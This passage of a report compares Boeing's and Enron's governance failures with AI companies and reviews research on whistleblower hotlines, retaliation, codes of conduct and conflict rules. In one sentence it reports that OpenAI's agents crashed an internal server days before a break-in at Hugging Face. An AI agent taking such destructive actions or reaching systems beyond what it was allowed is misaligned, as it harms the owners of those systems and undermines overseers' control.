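Boeing also built up an internal reporting channel called Speak Up, and its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, urged "all teammates to use their voices". Congress had ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture in 2020, and the review panel published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel included FAA officials and people from airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. It conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

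The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who checked aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, and that constant changes to safety training and procedures confused people. Boeing had reorganised the unit that did work for the FAA to protect its staff from interference. The panel considered this an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate, particularly when ranking staff for pay and furloughs (temporary unpaid leave), according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024).

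That finding is more useful than a general complaint about culture because it identifies a specific power that managers still had. A manager who would never dismiss an engineer for using Speak Up could still rank her lower on the next pay list, and she would struggle to prove why. Companies could reduce this risk by having someone outside the reporting line check the rankings of anyone who has recently raised a concern.

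In Boeing's earlier failure, the board lacked information on aircraft safety because nobody had required reports on it. By 2024 the problem was that staff did not trust the reporting channel. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The panel had given Boeing six months to produce a plan, but the head of the FAA cut this to 90 days, according to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell (2024), whereas an internal hotline has no comparable way to set its own company a deadline.

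In January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Shareholders sued again, alleging that Boeing's directors had ignored warnings about manufacturing and approved production targets that the company could not safely meet. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, explain that the board and its committees had by then received detailed reports on safety and management's response. The three are Boeing's lawyers in the case, so they have an interest in presenting the ruling as a vindication.

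The shareholders argued that the many reports of manufacturing risks were themselves a red flag. The court agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". This is sensible as a legal rule, because directors who could be liable for every worrying report would have a reason to ask for fewer. But under this rule, a board with a working system can meet its legal duty and still preside over a dangerous accident. The quality of the reports is also limited by what employees are willing to tell the people who write them.

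### How far AI companies resemble Enron and Boeing

Enron is most relevant when an executive's subordinates have to judge a deal in which he has a stake. Some OpenAI employees avoided writing down their views on Altman's proposal to invest in Helion, the fusion company he partly owns, and McMahon's experience shows why they might hold back. But Fastow ran the partnerships and profited from their deals, whereas Altman says he recused himself on both sides of Helion's first agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI refused the later investment. The comparison is also limited because the harm at Enron was financial. Thousands of its employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. Nothing in Enron's conflict policy would help a board decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

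An AI company's board could repeat Enron's mistake with waivers when it makes exceptions to safety rules. Suppose the company's policy forbids releasing a model that fails a certain test, and the board allows the release anyway on six conditions, such as extra monitoring and weekly reviews. The board has replaced a prohibition with six tasks that someone has to carry out under commercial pressure. That may still be the right decision if the test was badly designed. But the directors should name one person to verify each condition and require that person to report to them directly, which Enron's board never did.

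Boeing's case is closer than Enron's to an AI company's release decision. Boeing's staff had to judge safety while the company was rushing to deliver a product, and Boeing employed many of the people acting for the regulator. Like Boeing, OpenAI had a warning when its agents crashed an internal server days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The gap was much shorter than Boeing's and nobody died, but both companies carried on before they fully understood what had gone wrong.

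The comparison is weaker for outside checks, which are stronger in aviation. Aviation has agreed technical standards, so an engineer can often point to the requirement a design fails. Investigators could trace both MAX crashes to the same software and sensor, and regulators could ground the whole fleet. AI companies still write most of their own danger thresholds, and experts disagree about what many test results mean. California can fine a developer that breaks its published safety framework, but it can't order the company to withdraw a model. A severe enough AI accident could also do its worst damage before anyone had learned from a smaller one.

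This makes internal rules more important at AI companies than at Boeing, where they were only one layer of protection. Boeing also shows that an outside regulator is not enough if it depends too much on the company. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which relied on Boeing's employees for much of the checking. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but the later expert panel also found problems with how the arrangement protected those employees. Under the White House accord, AI companies choose their own auditors, who could face similar pressure and would have no power to stop a release.

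## What research says about codes, conflict rules and hotlines

Famous cases such as Enron and Boeing give a skewed picture of how well company rules work, because a hotline that stops a fraud early rarely makes the news. Researchers have tried to correct for this by studying hundreds of companies at once. Their evidence is strongest on hotlines and retaliation, and weaker on board guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies.

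### Testing hotlines with invented concerns

To test hotlines, Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, drew a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized American listed companies and sent nearly all of them four questions about possible bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. He used web forms or email and gave each company two weeks to reply.

A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a broken web link. At one company, an employee used caller ID to ring back a supposedly anonymous caller. Another company accepted "anonymous" emails only from staff's company accounts. Thirteen per cent of companies discouraged anonymous reporting in their codes of conduct, and those likely to have weak financial controls did so more often.

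Most companies with a working channel answered. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, puts the share that failed to respond in time at about 10 per cent. But the answers varied. One question concerned a city councillor who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school and might later influence a planning decision that affected the company. Most companies asked for more details. Of the 46 that gave a definite answer, about half approved the request and half refused.

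The main weakness is that Soltes did not follow up, so he measured replies rather than investigations. He quotes a manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year that nobody investigated adequately before 2014. One scheme that callers had reported repeatedly over two years cost ADT more than $100,000, when a prompt investigation might have limited the loss to $7,000. Soltes also left out small companies, whose hotlines are probably worse.

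An AI company could easily run a similar test on itself. Ten days before a fictional launch, a director could file a realistic report that a safety test had been skipped, then time how long the report took to reach someone with the authority to delay a launch.

### What a high number of reports means

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American listed companies. The data came from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's hotline. About 55 per cent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and 8 per cent concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7 per cent concerned accounting, the one subject for which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a channel.

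Companies that received more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. The two researchers' post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A company whose use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average company and a clearly active one, had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

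The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and what share of them staff report. Suppose one company has 100 problems and staff report 10 per cent of them, while another has 40 and staff report half. The second company receives 20 reports and the first only 10, although the first has more problems. The second company's managers also have a chance to fix half of its problems before anyone sues.

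But the reports themselves may not prevent the lawsuits. Companies that used their reporting systems actively were also older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance tended to use them less. Careful managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits in other ways, such as by training supervisors well. Stubben and Welch adjusted for differences they could measure, but a manager's care is hard to measure. A company that only added a hotline might therefore benefit much less than these figures suggest.

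Some executives treat a low number of reports as a success. According to an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), many leadership teams aimed to receive none, which a company can achieve by not telling employees the reporting system exists. The point is sound, although NAVEX sells hotlines and benefits from the argument that more reports are good.

The share of reports that investigators confirm can help show whether staff are keeping quiet. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) found that workers became more selective about the harassment they reported to the federal employment regulator when unemployment rose or unemployment benefits fell. This suggests that more of them were keeping quiet because losing their jobs would hurt more. If reports to OpenAI's hotline fell after the October 2026 dismissals while the confirmed share rose, staff were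 probably reporting only their strongest cases. Better investigations could also raise the confirmed share, so the company would need to check that its methods had not changed.

A channel can also do harm if the people it exposes face few consequences. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, a 2023 laboratory experiment, tested systems with mild and hesitant punishment, which its authors consider usual in practice. A laboratory game leaves out careers and colleagues, so the result is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of what would happen at a real company.

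### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposed frauds. From 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, they removed suits that looked frivolous and those against companies with less than $750 million in assets, which left 216 alleged frauds at American companies. They found about 800 news articles on each case.

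Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds. The media and regulators outside finance exposed 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Employees can learn about a fraud through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it.

In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute this largely to the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for some of the many differences between healthcare and other industries.

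The sample contains only frauds that became public. If an employee used a hotline and the company fixed the problem quietly, there was probably no lawsuit and no entry in the data, so the study can't show how often internal channels work. It may also understate employees' role, because some journalists could have relied on secret tips from staff.

### Surveys of retaliation

In a 2024 survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries, 46 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered for it, according to the Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation*. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a research and membership organisation, found the same percentage worldwide in its 2020 and 2023 reports, according to Jaeger.

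Other surveys give very different results, depending on whom the researchers ask and what they count. The accounting firm EY surveyed both board members and staff. Researchers at UMass Amherst examined what happened to employees who filed sexual harassment complaints. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied people who had sued under the False Claims Act.

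| People asked or studied | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who raised a concern (Institute of Business Ethics) | Retaliation or personal disadvantage | 46% |
| Board members (EY) | Suffered retaliation or saw someone else suffer after a report | 40% |
| Employees (EY) | The same | 16% |
| Employees who filed sexual harassment complaints (UMass Amherst) | Some form of retaliation | 68% |
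| Employees who sued under the False Claims Act (Dey and colleagues) | Some form of retaliation | 79% |

People who were treated badly after complaining are more likely to sue, so the last two figures are weak evidence of what happens after an ordinary hotline report. EY's figures include retaliation that people only witnessed, so a case with many witnesses can be counted many times. Surveys also measure what employees believe. Someone who blames retaliation for a bad review after reporting a problem may be right, or may have deserved the review.

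The rates also vary by country and over time. The British rate in the Institute of Business Ethics survey was 29 per cent, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. The US rate doubled from 22 per cent in 2013 to 44 per cent in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). ECI updated its survey in 2017, which might explain part of the increase.

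These figures leave out people who stayed silent. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, reports that half of employees who witness misconduct don't report it. If employees who expect the worst treatment are the least likely to speak up, those who do report face less danger than the silent ones would have faced.

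### The claim about 90 per cent of retaliation cases

AIWI, citing research by Kohn and colleagues, says that internal reporters account for over 90 per cent of retaliation cases. Even if this is right, an engineer deciding whether to use a hotline needs to know what share of internal reporters suffer retaliation, which the figure does not measure.

The share of retaliation cases brought by people who reported internally does not show whether internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because it also depends on how many people used each route. If 10,000 people report problems inside their companies and 500 go straight to a regulator, and 900 of the first group and 100 of the second later bring retaliation cases, internal reporters account for 90 per cent of the cases. But only 9 per cent of them brought a case, compared with 20 per cent of those who went to the regulator. With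 only 3,000 internal reporters and the same number of cases, their share would still be 90 per cent, but 30 per cent of them would have brought a case, and reporting internally would look more dangerous.

Researchers would need a count of everyone who reported internally to choose between them. Dey and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't see internal complaints that never reached the authorities. The nearly two million reports at the companies Stubben and Welch studied suggest that the total is very large, but most of those reports concerned personnel matters, and many people who suffer retaliation never bring a case.

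AIWI gives a better reason for caution. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect people from retaliation if they report to their company but not to the SEC. An engineer who thinks her company is misleading investors could therefore gain legal protection by reporting to the SEC, however risky hotlines are on average.

### Reducing the cost of speaking up

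People report more when losing their job would hurt them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits. After the increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties, suggesting that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely.

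*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, another version of the study, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 per cent. This is a large extrapolation, because unemployment benefits replace only part of a worker's wages and no real law prevents every dismissal. The benefits would also matter little to an AI researcher with $2 million in equity. A firm promise that she would keep the equity would probably matter much more to her.

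*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) provides the best evidence that protecting employees from retaliation can prevent physical harm. Between the 1970s and 1990s, courts in many American states began to forbid employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. The researchers compared states that had made this change with states that had not yet done so. Workplace injury and illness rates fell by 11 to 13 per cent in the states with the new protections, and employers there complied better with safety rules.

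Protections passed by state legislatures had less consistent effects, and they worked better where employers faced large penalties. This suggests that the $10,000 maximum official fine in California's AI law may be too small to have much effect, although employees can also sue under the law. The study can't fully separate the effect of whistleblowing from that of compensation claims, which also give employers a reason to prevent injuries. The companies in the study also had thousands of injuries to learn from, while AI developers have no comparable record of serious accidents.

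Cash rewards also lead to more reports. Dey and colleagues examined more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, using three appeals court decisions that had made such suits more rewarding in some parts of the country. The affected courts received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits, and a larger share ended in a settlement. The share of people who reported internally first did not fall, although critics had feared that rewards would make people bypass their employers.

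In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos traced what happened to up to 1,168 whistleblowers. More than a third said their employer had dismissed them. Over the following ten years, their incomes were up to $6,500 a year lower than those of similar colleagues. This figure is rough because the researchers estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. The expected reward was about $140,000, enough to replace $6,500 a year for about 21 years. Ordinary staff bore most of the losses, while middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much.

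This scheme would be hard to copy for AI safety. Rewards under the False Claims Act are a share of the money the government recovers, and it recovers nothing from a launch that is dangerous but lawful. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for a confirmed warning, but someone would have to decide what counted as confirmation when the accident had not happened.

### Board guidelines and codes of conduct

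In 1994, after a crisis in which it had removed senior executives, the board of General Motors adopted 28 guidelines for its own work. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, then asked other large companies whether they would do something similar and graded their replies. In *The Active Board of Directors and Performance of the Large Publicly Traded Corporation* (1998), Ira Millstein, a lawyer who had advised General Motors' outside directors, and the economist Paul MacAvoy found that companies with good grades earned better returns than others in the early 1990s.

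A good reply to a pension fund is only a rough sign of a good board, and successful companies may have had more time to write a good reply. Millstein also had a personal stake in the guidelines' reputation. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), found that companies whose boards were more independent did not perform better. Struggling companies tended to add independent directors but did not improve as a result.

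Neither study shows whether guidelines make a company safer. If a board delayed a dangerous model for a month at a cost of $500 million, a study of shareholder returns would count that as a failure unless the delay also prevented a loss to the company.

Research on codes of conduct measures behaviour more directly but is just as divided. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), by Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz, reviewed 79 studies. About 35 per cent found that codes worked, 16 per cent found a weak effect and 33 per cent found none. Most of the rest had mixed results, and one found that a code could make things worse. The studies defined codes and good behaviour differently, and many relied on people's accounts of their own conduct. Comparing companies with and without a code also hides how much enforcement matters, since Enron would have been grouped with companies that enforced theirs.

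### Disclosing, approving and waiving conflicts

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students looked briefly at jars of coins from a distance and guessed how much money each held, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. The researchers paid some advisers when the students' guesses were accurate and others when the guesses were high, and told some of the students about this incentive.

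Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those whose incentive was hidden suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. One explanation is that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate. Guessers who knew of the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than when the incentive was secret.

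The results of a one-off experiment with coins may not fully apply to boards, because the advisers in it have no reputation to protect and a board can investigate a claim or ask someone else. A later paper, *Nothing to Declare* (2014) by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict often did so when they knew they would have to disclose it. A disclosure requirement therefore probably helps most before an executive buys a stake. Once he has one, directors should get advice from someone without a conflict, because they may not know how far to discount the executive's advice.

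*Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same* (2012), by Michael Ryngaert and Shawn Thomas, separates related-person transactions that began before the other party became an insider from those that began afterwards. Only the second group was associated with lower company value and profitability. Troubled companies may make more such deals, so the deals did not necessarily cause the poor results. But the finding is a reason to look harder at a contract that an executive proposes with a company he already partly owns, as Altman did with Helion.

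There is also some evidence that approval by people without a conflict can restrain insiders. In *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (2020), Jesse Fried, Ehud Kamar and Yishay Yafeh studied a 2011 Israeli reform that let minority shareholders veto the pay of executives who controlled the company. That pay then fell. These shareholders could refuse without risking their jobs, whereas a committee of directors whom the controlling shareholder can replace, as at SpaceX, may be less willing to refuse.

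Companies sometimes waive conflict rules in advance. Since 2000, Delaware has let them give up their claim to business opportunities that come to directors or executives, as SpaceX has done for Musk. Gabriel Rauterberg and Eric Talley, in *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* (2017), found that many public companies had adopted such waivers and that investors on average reacted well to them. A waiver can help a company attract an investor who backs several firms in the same industry. But share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and an average across many companies is weak evidence about one whose chief executive runs several competing businesses.

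### Applying the research to AI companies

None of these studies measures how well guidelines, conflict policies or hotlines work at AI developers. The samples of listed companies may include some of the developers' parent companies, but the researchers did not examine AI work separately. The grades from AIWI and the Future of Life Institute don't measure whether the rules change decisions.

The findings on retaliation probably apply best to AI companies. AI engineers, like other workers, have to weigh giving a warning against the risk to their careers, and they have more money at stake than most. Soltes's test should apply well too, because no company can receive reports through a disconnected phone line.

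It is less clear whether a hotline would prevent a catastrophe. An employee who reports fraud often knows a fact that managers are hiding. At an AI company, everyone may have seen the same unclear test result and disagree about what it means. An employee could use a hotline to correct a false summary of the result, but the report wouldn't settle the disagreement if nobody knows what the result means.

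Rare disasters are also very hard to study, and nobody should want to wait for enough of them to show whether better reporting helps. Suppose each of ten AI companies has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident every year, and better reporting would halve that chance. Over 20 years, researchers would expect two accidents without better reporting and one with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

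Researchers could instead measure what happens before an accident, such as how many safety reports reach a director before the launch they concern and how many lead to another test or a delay. NAVEX has already shared data from other clients without names or the text of reports, so Anthropic could in principle allow a similar study. The results would be uncertain because there are only a few AI companies and probably few serious reports, but they would be more relevant than evidence from shareholder lawsuits.
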